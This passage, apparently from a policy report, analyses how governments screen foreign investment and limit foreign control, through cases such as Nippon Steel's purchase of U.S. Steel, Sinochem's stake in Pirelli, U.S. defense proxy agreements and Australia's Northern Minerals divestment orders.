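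Deals completed by January 17, 2028, or under review on that date, remain outside the new rules.

### Who decides and how much will still differ

The member state where the investment takes place makes the decision. Other member states can send comments and the Commission can issue an opinion, up to 15 months after completion if the deciding state did not report the deal to them. The deciding state must give their views "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it does not have to follow them. It may also decline to review the deal if it explains why in writing.

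If officials find a likely danger, they must first try to mitigate it, such as by changing the investor's voting rights or limiting its access to technology. They may prohibit or unwind the investment only if nothing else would be adequate.

The EU institutions have more power over a government that blocks too many investments than over one that allows too many. Reyntjens and Jorna describe how Hungary vetoed an insurance deal between VIG and Aegon in April 2021. In February 2022, the Commission, which had authority over the deal under EU merger law, ordered Hungary to withdraw the veto. The new regulation leaves that merger power in place but does not let the Commission stop an investment that a national government wants to approve.

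Raphaël Glucksmann, who led the European Parliament's work on the regulation, welcomed it as an end to the "wilful blindness" of member states that had let foreign actors take over sensitive businesses. But he said the work on foreign investment was unfinished, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Protecting EU strategic sectors from risky foreign investments*. Mondaq's *A further step towards EU coordinated foreign direct investment screening* describes the agreed text as closer to the position of the Council, which represents the national governments, than to the Parliament's.

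The law firm A&O Shearman expects a more harmonized process but writes in *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* that "substantial differentiation will remain". Member states can cover more sectors than the regulation requires and keep broader national rules, such as Italy's special powers over strategic companies. They also decide which transport, energy and digital businesses are critical.

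Member states can even set their own voting thresholds for screening, although recital 15 describes influence broadly. If Germany screened only stakes of 10 percent or more in ventilator makers, a Korean company could buy 8 percent of one without a review, despite its hold over the supply of valves. A neighboring country with a 5 percent threshold would review the same purchase, and the recital would help its officials assess the company's leverage.

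## Removing control while leaving the shares at U.S. Steel and Pirelli

A government that distrusts a foreign owner can take away its power over some decisions while letting it keep its shares and dividends, instead of forcing it to sell. Under the new EU regulation, officials are to try this before they prohibit a deal. The United States did it when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025. Italy has done it twice to Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned chemicals group with a large stake in the tire maker Pirelli, and American defense officials have long done it to the foreign owners of military contractors.

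Officials who take a power away from an owner have to name the power and choose someone else to hold it. Their orders and agreements are therefore some of the most specific public evidence of what governments think control consists of.

### How the U.S. Steel deal went from prohibition to approval

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for $14.9 billion. Pandya reports that 98 percent of the shares voted at a special meeting in April 2024 were cast in favor of the sale. President Biden had already said that the company should not fall into foreign hands. CFIUS told the companies in August that it saw a national security risk, but by December it had not reached a conclusion, and it left the decision to Biden without a recommendation.

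Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register, made the two findings the law requires for a President to prohibit a deal. The companies sued, claiming his reasons were political, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*.

President Trump had also opposed the takeover as a candidate, but in April 2025 he told CFIUS to review it again from the beginning and to say whether any measures the companies proposed would be enough. On June 13 he amended Biden's order so that the purchase could go ahead if the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. The deal closed on June 18. Nippon Steel bought all of the shares at $55 each, the price it had offered in 2023, as DW notes.

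### What Nippon Steel agreed to

The companies published a summary of the agreement rather than the full text. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, set out its main terms:

- Nippon Steel will invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028.
- U.S. Steel will remain an American corporation with its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and will keep enough capacity in the United States to meet demand there.
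- U.S. citizens will hold a majority of the board seats and the key management jobs, including that of chief executive.
- Nippon Steel will not interfere if U.S. Steel seeks action under American trade law.
- Three independent directors will form a Government Security Committee, which supervises compliance, approves important decisions on trade measures, and reports to both the board and the government.

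The promise about trade law deals with a conflict of interest. An American steelmaker might want tariffs on Japanese steel, and a Japanese parent would have good reason to discourage it from asking for them.

Nippon Steel can appoint up to eight directors, including two independent U.S. citizens to whom CFIUS may object. When U.S. Steel announced its board in July 2025, four of the seven directors were U.S. citizens, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025). They were the chief executive, David Burritt, and three new independent directors. The other three included Takahiro Mori, Nippon Steel's vice chairman.

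### The golden share

U.S. Steel also issued a golden share to the government. The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot transfer it. It lets the government appoint and remove one independent director, and it requires the government's consent for certain decisions. Friedman and colleagues write that governments usually take such shares when they privatize a company, and that the shares are rare in the United States. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global knew of no other company that had issued stock to the American government.

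While Donald Trump is President, the company's charter, its founding document, requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee", according to an Associated Press report in Spotlight PA (2025). At any other time, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* adds that anything the company does without the required consent is void.

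In November 2025 Trump appointed William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise these powers for him. The *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) also named David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Kimmitt can therefore use the veto, but Trump can take that power back.

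The published list of vetoes overlaps with the ten important matters by which American law defines control:

| Important matter in the American definition | Decisions that need consent at U.S. Steel |
|---|---|
| Closing, moving or altering facilities | Closing or idling certain American plants; moving production or jobs abroad |
| Major expenditures and investments | Reducing the promised investment; making material acquisitions of competing American businesses |
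| Reorganizing or merging the company | Certain mergers and consolidations; moving the company's legal home abroad |
| Significant contracts | Certain decisions on buying supplies from abroad |
| Operating budget, debt and dividends | None, apart from the promised investment |
| Appointing and dismissing senior managers | None, though key managers must be U.S. citizens |
| New lines of business | None |
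| Confidential information and staff with sensitive access | None |

The government can also block a change to the company's name or headquarters. Neither is on the list of important matters, although a new headquarters might involve moving some of the company's operations.

In the Treasury Department's example, a foreign investor with 9 percent of a company had control because it could veto important matters. If a foreign investor held the U.S. Steel golden share, CFIUS would probably reach the same conclusion. The rules don't apply to the American government because it is not a foreign person, but their definition of control fits its position well.

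Nippon Steel also still has control. It owns all the ordinary shares and chooses most of the directors, so it can presumably replace the chief executive with another American. The company and the government resemble the partners in the Treasury's joint venture example, who both have control because each can stop the other. The government's power is narrower, though, since it can keep a plant open but cannot choose what the plant makes or who manages it.

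### Whether anyone has used the veto

In 2025 Trump claimed to have vetoed the closure of U.S. Steel's operation in Granite City, Illinois. Burritt denied this in a 2026 interview, CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the company had recently restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. He also said that nothing in the golden share "prevents us from doing what we want to do", but acknowledged that the company would need approval to close a plant.

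In June 2026 a reporter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the government had exercised the share, and he replied, "A little bit" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). The influence he described was less formal than a veto. When the company considers cuts, officials talk to its managers about ways to grow instead, and Burritt can call Lutnick or the President directly. Lutnick also suggested that the two sides had agreed often enough to make a veto unnecessary.

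Burritt told Semafor in *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) that the share had not altered the company's strategy. He may be right, but he has to keep on good terms with the officials who hold the veto. The share could also affect strategy without a formal veto, because managers who expect a refusal are unlikely to propose a closure at all. The American definition avoids this problem by counting power "whether or not exercised". To find out how much the share had changed, an official would need to compare the company's internal plans from before and after the deal.

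The parties also have not fully agreed on what the share means. Pandya notes that Trump said in May 2025 that U.S. Steel would be "controlled by the United States", and Nippon Steel's president later spoke of a "minor difference in views" about the government's authority.

### What Italy took from Sinochem in 2023

In early 2023 Sinochem owned 37 percent of Pirelli through an Italian holding company, Marco Polo International Italy. Camfin, an investment company controlled by Pirelli's chief executive, Marco Tronchetti Provera, owned 14 percent. The two shareholders had a pact about how to run Pirelli, and in March Sinochem told the Italian government that they planned to update it.

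The government could review the new pact even though nobody was buying shares. Italy's "golden power" law allows it to block or attach conditions to certain decisions and deals in strategic companies. Since the pandemic, according to fDi Intelligence, the law has also required companies with critical technology to report changes in how shareholders control them. Pirelli qualified because of Cyber Tyre, its system of sensors in tires that collect data and send it to the car.

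The government's order of June 2023 did not change Sinochem's stake. According to MercoPress (2023), only Camfin could nominate candidates for chief executive, and any change to Pirelli's governance would face official scrutiny. Reuters' *Italy's government acts to curb Chinese influence on Pirelli* reports that strategic decisions by the board would need a qualified majority, which is a larger share of the votes than a simple majority. This would make it harder for directors chosen by Sinochem to pass such decisions.

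Italy thus gave the choice of chief executive, one of the most important powers in the company, to a shareholder with less than half of Sinochem's stake. Pirelli already had an Italian investor willing to take the lead, so Italy did not need an outside administrator like the one the Dutch court appointed at Nexperia.

### Did Sinochem still control Pirelli?

Pirelli's board decided in 2025 that Sinochem did not control the company. Decode39, an Italian news site, reports that nine of the 15 directors supported the resolution, five opposed it and one abstained. The opponents included the chairman, Jiao Jian, who came from Sinochem.

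Sinochem objected that the 2023 order had not taken away its voting rights. Marco Polo, its holding company, argued that the order did not deprive it of control but "presupposes it", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Marco Polo also said its stake was large enough to dominate shareholder meetings.

The two sides were talking about different powers. Pirelli could point to Sinochem's loss of the power to nominate the chief executive, and Sinochem to its votes, which might still decide a shareholder meeting if many small investors stayed away. Under the American definition, a "dominant minority" of the votes can give an investor control, so an American official might well have agreed with Sinochem.

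Pirelli also had a commercial reason for its conclusion about who controls it. The United States is an important market for its expensive tires and for Cyber Tyre, and American rules on connected vehicles restrict technology with links to China. A company's statement about who controls it is weak evidence when a government's decision depends on the answer. The board's resolution evidently did not solve Pirelli's regulatory problem, since management said it would keep talking to the main shareholders about bringing the company's governance into line with the American rules.

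In September 2025 the Italian government found that Sinochem had not violated the 2023 order (Reuters, 2025). Italy therefore could not blame the remaining problem on a breach, and would have to impose new conditions to reduce Sinochem's power.

### The 2026 order and Sinochem's retreat

In January 2026 Camfin announced that it would not renew the shareholder pact when it expired in May. It said that talks with Sinochem, which the Italian government had encouraged, had not produced a way to meet the American requirements in time.

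The government issued a second order on April 10. Sinochem could nominate no more than three directors, and none of them could be chair or chief executive. Fonte and Piovaccari (2026) report in *Italy tightens grip on Pirelli with curbs on Sinochem stake* that these restrictions last as long as Sinochem owns more than 9.99 percent of Pirelli. They took this as a sign that the government wanted Sinochem to reduce its stake, which was then 34 percent.

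Two companies in Sinochem's group asked an administrative court in Rome to annul the order, according to La Stampa's *Pirelli, i soci cinesi fanno ricorso al tar contro il Golden Power*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. On June 25, Pirelli's shareholders elected a board dominated by Camfin, with 58.07 percent of the votes, according to Reuters' *Pirelli appoints new board dominated by company veteran Tronchetti Provera*.

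Journal du Pneu's *Pirelli : Sinochem toujours plus proche de la sortie* (2026) reports that Sinochem then sold 14 percent of Pirelli in July to Lumina Crown, an investment company owned by the Czech businessman Michal Strnad, and another 6.44 percent on November 17, which left it with 13.67 percent. Camfin and another company linked to Tronchetti Provera now hold 29.9 percent. Sinochem would have to sell almost 4 percent more to escape the restrictions. It is reportedly considering selling all its shares, though it has not confirmed this.

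Italy never ordered Sinochem to sell any shares. But a large stake is worth less to an investor that wanted influence over the business and can no longer have much, and the 9.99 percent limit gave Sinochem another reason to sell. Conditions on control can therefore change ownership too, although Sinochem may have had other reasons for selling.

### Proxy agreements and special security agreements

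American defense officials use a more standardized method for companies that handle classified information. Such a company needs its own security clearance, separate from those of its employees. If it is under "foreign ownership, control or influence" (FOCI), it normally cannot get one unless the foreign owner accepts limits on its role.

The test for FOCI closely resembles the CFIUS definition of control, except that it concerns the power to decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. If a foreign company owns the contractor outright, officials usually choose between a proxy agreement and a special security agreement.

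Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to government-approved proxy holders, who must be U.S. citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the owner or the contractor. They join the board and run the business largely independently. The owner still receives the profits, but it has a say in only a few matters, such as selling or mortgaging the company's assets, merging it, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy. Several of these rights resemble the protections that CFIUS lets a minority investor have without treating it as a controller, so a sole owner can end up with little more power over the contractor than an investor with a 10 percent stake and only those protections.

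A special security agreement lets the owner keep a limited say in running the company. The owner can place its own representatives, known as inside directors, on the board, where they can take part in ordinary business decisions. Outside directors, who must be cleared U.S. citizens without ties to the owner, have to outnumber them. The agreement denies the owner and its representatives access to classified information. Because the owner still has some influence, the government may have to make a separate finding that giving the contractor access to the most sensitive material is in the national interest, which a proxy agreement does not require.

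The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, monitors both kinds of agreement, partly through annual reports and meetings. Each contractor's board also has a Government Security Committee. Its members are any company officers on the board who have clearances, plus the proxy holders under a proxy agreement or the outside directors under a special security agreement.

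The choice between a proxy agreement and a special security agreement depends on how much the government trusts the owner. An owner that wants to combine the contractor's work with its own will usually prefer a special security agreement, because it can do little more than collect the profits under a proxy agreement. U.S. Steel's arrangement is closer to a special security agreement. Nippon Steel has representatives on the board, and U.S. Steel has a committee with the same name, although the Treasury and Commerce departments monitor it.

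### Does screening give the government control?

The law professor Andrew Verstein studied these contractors in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018). According to Pandya's summary, Verstein argues that boardrooms "have quietly become instruments of national defense". Some of the contractors' directors have strong links to the security services but little business experience. In an ordinary American company, the shareholders choose the directors and can replace them. Verstein sees the contractors' boards as real examples of a board that serves several interests and answers to nobody in particular, which corporate lawyers had mostly discussed in theory.

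Pandya extends the argument to investment screening, saying that governments have accepted conditions as a substitute for domestic ownership because the conditions give them control. The government has in effect acquired a "controlling interest" without buying anything. Pandya describes this interest as metaphorical, but the golden share at U.S. Steel is close to a literal one.

The U.S. government intervened more aggressively in the failed takeover of Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and for a time had more say than the shareholders over who could run the company. Broadcom, then based in Singapore, made an offer in 2017 that Qualcomm's board rejected. Broadcom then asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. Qualcomm requested a review by CFIUS, which ordered Qualcomm to postpone the election. In March 2018 President Trump prohibited the takeover and barred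 all of Broadcom's candidates from standing for the board. The existing directors then won the election unopposed.

Pandya's argument is less convincing for milder conditions. According to Pandya's figures, CFIUS imposed conditions on 43 transactions in 2023, or 18 percent of that year's notices, so most deals that went through a full review had none. Many conditions also leave officials with no decision to make. Requiring a company to store its data in the United States limits its options, but tax and environmental laws also limit companies' options, and few people would say that the tax authorities control the companies.

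A better dividing line may be whether officials can decide each case as it arises. If a contract requires a plant to stay open until a certain date, the company knows what it may do and can plan around the rule. If the company needs an official's permission to close the plant, it has to consider what the official wants, and the official can ask for something in return. On that view, the golden share and the right to reject directors give the government some control, while a fixed rule on data storage does not.

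### The defense that conditions are milder than prohibition

The usual answer to Pandya's complaint is that blocking a deal is worse for everyone involved. Under Biden's order, Nippon Steel would have owned none of U.S. Steel, and U.S. Steel's shareholders would have kept shares they had voted to sell. Under the agreement, the shareholders received $55 a share and Nippon Steel got the company. Burritt told Semafor that the spending commitment gave U.S. Steel more certainty than it had as a public company. Conditions can also address a specific danger more closely than a ban can. If officials fear that a foreign owner will close blast furnaces, they can keep a veto over closures and still allow the investment.

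This defense is strong if the government would have been justified in prohibiting the deal, but much weaker if the danger was small, because the threat of prohibition lets officials demand things that have little to do with security. A veto over the name "United States Steel Corporation", for example, is hard to explain as a security measure. Friedman and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether Nippon Steel offered the $11 billion or the government asked for it.

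Nippon Steel saw the conditions before it paid and could have abandoned the purchase, but Sinochem was already Pirelli's largest shareholder when Italy imposed its conditions, so it could only comply, sue or sell. It could still choose when to sell shares and to whom, which a forced sale might not have allowed.

### An owner to punish and people to take over

All of these remedies need an owner that the government can identify and punish. In each case, the owner can understand the threat of punishment and has something to lose. Nippon Steel signed an agreement and has billions of dollars at stake in the United States. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks such an agreement $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), Trump also reserved the power to issue further orders against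 the buyers or U.S. Steel. Sinochem's stake loses value if Italy restricts it further. The foreign owner of a defense contractor can lose the contracts that made the business worth buying.

The remedies also need trustworthy people to make decisions in the owner's place. Italy relied on Camfin, whose controlling shareholder, Tronchetti Provera, had run Pirelli for decades. The American government relies on proxy holders and outside directors, and it can investigate their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct before clearing them. It assumes they will understand the business well enough to judge for themselves. If they instead approved whatever the company's software recommended, the government would have replaced the directors without changing who or what made the decisions.

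## Finding concealed control in the Northern Minerals case

Nippon Steel and Sinochem both declared their stakes, so American and Italian officials knew whose power they were limiting. An investor who expects a refusal may instead buy through several people or companies that appear unrelated, each with a stake too small to attract much attention. Officials have to find the connection before they can tell who controls the company.

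Australia has been dealing with a case like this since 2023. Northern Minerals, a listed company based in Perth, plans to mine dysprosium and terbium at Browns Range, in the north of Western Australia. These rare earth metals are used in heat-resistant magnets for weapons and electric motors. Almost 99 percent of the world's dysprosium comes from China, according to a company figure reported in Japan Today's *Australia orders China-linked investors to sell stakes in rare earths firm*.

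### The 2023 refusal and the other buyers

In 2022 Yuxiao Fund, a company incorporated in Singapore, held 9.98 percent of Northern Minerals. A Chinese businessman, Wu Tao, controls the fund, according to Creamer Media's *Australia sues China-linked rare earths investors*. In August 2022 Yuxiao asked the Australian government for permission to raise its stake to 19.9 percent. Treasurer Jim Chalmers, the minister who decides such cases, refused on February 15, 2023, and ordered Yuxiao not to go above 9.98 percent.

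Another investor, Indian Ocean International Shipping and Service Company, bought about 2.84 percent of Northern Minerals between May 2022 and March 2023, according to the Australian Treasurer's *Concise statement* (2025), which set out the government's case in a later lawsuit. The purchases began nine months before the refusal, so they were not simply a reaction to it.

On September 6, 2023, Yuxiao and three other investors acquired shares. On June 2, 2024, Chalmers ordered the four investors and Indian Ocean to sell shares. The details below come from the Australian Treasurer's *Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers (Disposal of Interests in Northern Minerals Limited) Orders* (2024).

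| Investor | Location | Shares to sell | When acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuxiao Fund | Singapore | 80,000,000 | September 6, 2023 |
| Black Stone Resources | British Virgin Islands | 166,666,667 | September 6, 2023 |
| Indian Ocean | United Arab Emirates | 165,035,368 | May 2022 to March 2023 |
| Ximei Liu | China | 100,000,000 | September 6, 2023 |
| Xi Wang | Singapore | 101,871,597 | September 6 and October 2023 |

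Together these shares made up 10.37 percent of the company (Poddar, 2025, *Australia sues China-linked firm over rare earths stake breach*). The investors had until September 2, 2024, to sell them and could not sell to their own associates. The orders did not cover the 485 million shares that Yuxiao had held in 2022, so the government was apparently not trying to remove Yuxiao from the company altogether.

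### How Australian law treats associates

The Treasurer can review certain purchases that he thinks may raise a national security concern. In this case the purchase had to give the investor an interest of more than 10 percent, and Indian Ocean held only 2.84 percent. But Australian law adds an investor's interest to those of its associates, and Chalmers considered Indian Ocean an associate of Yuxiao. Because Yuxiao already held 9.98 percent, almost any purchase by an associate would take their combined interest over the threshold. Chalmers could then order a sale if he was satisfied, after his review, that the result was contrary to national security.

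The American rule on acting in concert serves a similar purpose, but officials applying it still have to decide whether the investors together control the company. In Australia, once officials have shown that two investors are associates, they only have to add up their percentage stakes.

The associate rule can also apply to investors who pose little danger. According to Hamilton Locke's *Australia's FIRB regime overhaul*, a law firm's summary of reforms announced in May 2026, the government wants to be able to switch the rule off for low-risk investors. For everyone else, it plans to widen the definition of an associate to include anyone with an interest of 10 percent or more and lenders whose loans give them influence. It also wants to review some loans and long-term purchase contracts that give an outsider influence over a company without owning any of its shares. These changes need new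 legislation, and the firm did not expect a draft before late 2026.

### What linked the holders

In his court document, the Treasurer asserted that Indian Ocean was an associate of Yuxiao but did not set out the evidence. The disposal orders contain some clues about the wider group.

Four of the five investors in the 2024 orders acquired shares on the same day. Real International Resources, which Chalmers ordered to sell in 2026, began acquiring its shares that day too, and it has the same British Virgin Islands address as Black Stone. Qogir Trading & Service, a Hong Kong company that also had to sell in 2026, started buying on September 2, 2024, the deadline for complying with the 2024 orders.

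None of this is strong evidence. When a company issues new shares, investors who have never met will acquire them on the same day. The shared address belongs to a corporate services office, which may well serve many unrelated companies. Qogir's timing could be a coincidence.

The share counts for another Hong Kong company, Hong Kong Ying Tak, are harder to dismiss. According to Northern Minerals' *Treasurer Issues New Disposal Orders over ~ 17.6% of NTU Shares* (2026), Chalmers had reason to believe that Ying Tak had acquired 361,538,264 shares, about 3.79 percent of the company, in breach of the 2024 orders. UA.News' *King says nationalization of Northern Minerals is possible*, citing an Australian television report, says that three investors had transferred their shares to Ying Tak. The 2024 orders required Black Stone, Liu and Wang to sell a total of 368,538,264 shares, exactly 7 million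 more than Ying Tak's figure. This strongly suggests that Ying Tak received nearly all the shares those three had to sell.

Even this would not prove a breach, because the three investors were free to sell to Ying Tak if it was not their associate. Officials would still need evidence that they were associates, such as shared funding or messages about how to vote.

### Indian Ocean's transfers to its own director

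Indian Ocean's response to the 2024 orders was much easier to challenge. In late July 2024 it transferred all its Northern Minerals shares to Jing Tian, its sole director and shareholder. She transferred them back on July 30 and received them again on August 6. Later that month she transferred her ownership of Indian Ocean to Ning Lyu, who also replaced her as director. By the September deadline, Indian Ocean no longer held the shares, and Tian no longer had a formal role in it.

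Chalmers sued Indian Ocean and Tian in June 2025. He argued that Tian had been an associate of Indian Ocean when she received the shares, so it did not matter that she left afterward. On January 30, 2026, the Federal Court declared that the transfer had breached the disposal order. It ordered them to pay 14 million Australian dollars in penalties, according to the Australian Treasurer's *Foreign investors penalised for breach of Australian laws* (2026). The case was the first that a Treasurer had brought under Australia's foreign investment laws, which were introduced in 1975.

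The government could prove this breach from Tian's formal position as director and owner. It did not have to show that Indian Ocean was working with Yuxiao, so the outcome gives little guidance on proving an arrangement between investors with no formal connection.

### The 2026 orders

On May 17, 2026, Chalmers ordered six more investors to sell a combined 17.58 percent of Northern Minerals by July 2. Real International had to sell 6.48 percent, Qogir 5.48 percent and Ying Tak 1 percent. The other three were two individuals in China and Vastness Investment Group, Northern Minerals' largest shareholder.

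Vastness held 7.7 percent of the company but had to sell only a 2.84 percent stake, according to Head Topics' *Chinese Investors Ordered to Divest Shares in Rare Earth Miner*. Earlier in 2026, Vastness called for a shareholder vote to remove the company's chair, Adam Handley, but it withdrew the proposal in March and did not explain either decision.

Ying Tak, Real International and Qogir did not comply with the orders. In July Chalmers barred them from voting or using any other shareholder rights at the company's meetings. Hsiao (2026), in *Australia strips voting rights from China-linked holdouts in rare-earths miner*, interprets this as a sign that Australia now intends to police foreign ownership continuously, rather than only when an investor buys.

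A voting ban is easier to enforce than an order to sell. A foreign shareholder can ignore an order to sell, and the government may then have to pursue the shareholder abroad. But Northern Minerals holds its meetings under Australian law and can presumably refuse to count a banned shareholder's votes. The Dutch court had less success with Nexperia's factory in Dongguan because it needed people in China to obey.

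The ban has not settled who will own the shares. At the end of July, the six investors still held most of the shares they were required to sell. Resources Minister Madeleine King has since said that nationalizing the company is one option and that the uncertainty is delaying the mine. She also indicated that the investors had not paid government fines for failing to comply.

Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai quoted in *Australia's curb on Chinese rare-earth investors raises geopolitical risks* (Qi, 2026), objects that Australia has not publicly identified any concrete, verifiable danger from these investors. The general danger is easy to see, since Chinese investors could delay or redirect one of the few sources of dysprosium outside China. The criticism has more force about the links between the holders, because an investor whom officials wrongly identify as someone's associate can hardly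 rebut the claim without knowing its basis. In the United States, the *Ralls* ruling gave a buyer in that position the right to see the unclassified evidence.

### Who raised the alarm

Northern Minerals reported concerns about the beneficial ownership of its shares to the government's foreign investment officials in November 2025. The company says its report covered more shareholdings than the government has acted on so far. According to Capital Brief, the 2024 orders followed advice to the Treasurer from the Foreign Investment Review Board. The Treasurer's court document does not explain what prompted the inquiry that led to those orders.

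The company's managers were well placed to notice a problem because they could see who was joining the share register and knew which shareholders were trying to change the board. But they also had an interest in the outcome. Head Topics describes a series of attempts by investors linked to China to take over the board, one of which disrupted the tenure of Handley's predecessor in 2024. Officials should therefore treat a company's warning about hostile shareholders as a useful lead but check it independently.

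Officials are less likely to get such a warning if the managers welcome the investor. The same could be true of an AI-directed firm, because the managers who might report the problem would often be those who had handed their decisions to the system.

### What the parties told CFIUS in 2025

CFIUS also relies heavily on what companies tell it. According to CFIUS, the parties to deals filed 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025. These 347 filings covered a smaller number of deals, because in 37 cases the parties withdrew a notice and filed a new one within the same year. The committee also responded to 36 declarations by asking for a full notice, so some deals probably appear in both totals.

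The law required 51 of the 140 declarations, and the parties chose to file the rest. CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations without asking for anything more. It opened investigations into 114 of the 207 notices, or 55 percent. An investigation can open without any suspicion of wrongdoing, because staff may need more time, and because deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to investigation unless the committee finds beforehand that they will not harm national security.

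The parties withdrew 61 notices. They filed again in 51 of these cases and abandoned the deal in the other ten, either for commercial reasons or because they could not agree on conditions with CFIUS. CFIUS cleared 15 notices after adopting mitigation measures. Presidents decided two of the cases that CFIUS began reviewing that year.

These figures describe deals that the parties were willing to reveal. Most filers apparently cooperate after filing. CFIUS can respond to a declaration by opening a review on its own initiative, but it did so for none of the 925 declarations it counted between 2018 and 2025. It asked for a full notice in 214 of them.

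### Deals that CFIUS has to find for itself

A company hiding a foreign owner is unlikely to file voluntarily. The law requires CFIUS to tell Congress each year how it looks for non-notified transactions, how many it identified and how many it flagged for further review.

If staff find an unfiled deal and persuade the parties to submit a notice, the deal may be counted in both groups. The 207 notices are therefore an imperfect measure of what companies disclosed unprompted.

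The committee also reports on how well companies comply with mitigation agreements and on any penalties it imposes. Site visits and fines can show whether known investors keep their promises, but they reveal very little about investors the committee doesn't know about.

These figures don't show how many deals CFIUS misses. If its staff found 50 unfiled deals one year and 100 the next, investors might have hidden more deals in the second year, or the committee might have hired more people to look for them. A low number could mean that nearly everyone files or that the staff are bad at finding those who don't. The investigation rate doesn't help either, since investors who file may differ greatly from those who hide.

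Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of the number of unfiled deals. If one team found 50 deals, another found 40, and 20 were on both lists, the second team would have found 40 percent of the first team's deals. If it found the same share of all unfiled deals, there would be about 100, including about 30 that neither team found. But this assumes that every deal is equally easy to find. In practice both teams would tend to find the same careless investors and miss the same careful ones, so the estimate would be too low. It would be least reliable for deals in which someone had deliberately hidden the owner.

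### American ownership records

Officials looking for concealed control usually have to start with ownership records. A shareholder register may list only a holding company, or a broker that holds the shares for someone else. Officials then need a record of the human beings behind the listed shareholder.

In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to create such a record. It required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. The duty now applies only to companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state, and they do not have to report American owners.

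New York has a separate law for limited liability companies (LLCs), a common form of private company. The LLC Transparency Act took effect on January 1, 2026, but its main definitions come from the federal law, so the federal exemption also narrowed it to LLCs formed abroad that register in New York. Neither law would require a newly formed Delaware company to disclose to officials who was behind it.

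The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, favors tougher screening. Its paper *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026) argues that CFIUS's central problem is "corporate opacity", not long approval times. Swift and Soh say a foreign adversary can form an American company in minutes without naming its owners, and that Americans form more than 2 million companies a year, far too many for CFIUS to track. They also say FinCEN has exempted more than 99 percent of the companies Congress meant to cover. They cite FinCEN's 2022 rule for this, but the claim fits the 2025 exemption much better.

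They give three examples:

- **Wright USA:** In 2015 the Chinese group Fosun bought this insurer, which held personal details of tens of thousands of American intelligence officials. CFIUS examined the purchase only after it had closed.
- **Lattice Semiconductor:** In 2016 Canyon Bridge, an investment firm registered in Delaware, offered $1.3 billion for this American chip maker. The money came from the Chinese state. Canyon Bridge had planned to avoid a review, but Lattice and its lawyers persuaded it to file, and President Trump blocked the deal in 2017.
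- **A trailer park in Missouri:** Shell companies bought land next to the base that houses America's B-2 bombers, apparently without a CFIUS review. The owners were a Canadian couple with ties to Miles Guo, who says he was once affiliated with Chinese intelligence.

The Wright purchase supports the argument best. In the Lattice case, screening eventually worked, but only because the seller insisted on filing. The trailer park case shows how easily a buyer can go unnoticed near a sensitive site, but the ties to Guo are weak evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

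Better ownership records would also have limits. If a company lied about its owners, officials would need other evidence to detect the lie. Several of the Northern Minerals investors were people holding shares in their own names. A record of beneficial owners would probably have repeated those names unless someone admitted to acting for somebody else. Records would help more with the companies in the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong, but they might still not show whether the owners had agreed to act together.

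The EU's new regulation partly avoids this difficulty by letting officials count opaque ownership against an investor without first identifying the owner. An AI-directed firm would present a different problem, because even complete ownership records would not show how the firm made decisions.

### The case for the Known Investor Program

The Treasury Department has worked hard to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. In 2025 it launched a pilot of its Known Investor Program, which collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file, so the staff should already know a lot about the buyer when a deal arrives. The Treasury wants to attract more investment from allied countries and argues that the program will make the committee more efficient without weakening its reviews.

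According to Swift and Soh, the Treasury proposed to exclude investors that are on certain government restriction lists, are based in an adversary country, or have a significant presence in one. Participants would also have to disclose who owns them and their parent companies.

Swift and Soh support the program's aims and welcome the disclosure requirement. But they object that the program is voluntary, so investors with something to hide can stay out, and those who do disclose will mostly be fairly transparent already. They want full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, and they want Congress to let CFIUS review some businesses that foreigners set up from scratch, such as those near military sites.

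Their criticism is right about what the program can detect, but it does not show that faster approval is wasted effort. As Swift and Soh acknowledge, staff could use the time they save on familiar investors to review riskier deals. Staff time is scarce. In 2025 the committee had considerable staffing shortages, and it had to pause the deadlines on active cases when government funding lapsed. AI-directed firms could eventually add to its caseload. The program will help with concealed owners only if the Treasury uses the saved staff time to look for them.

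## Applying the rules to a firm directed by an AI system

In each case so far, officials or judges had to decide who held power over a company and what to do about it. The table compares their decisions.

| Case | Who counted as controller | What triggered review | What power they had | Evidence of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | ByteDance | Purchase of Musical.ly, then a 2024 statute | Adjusting the feed; reaching user data | Ownership of the algorithm; duties under Chinese law | Sale, with no cooperation on the algorithm |
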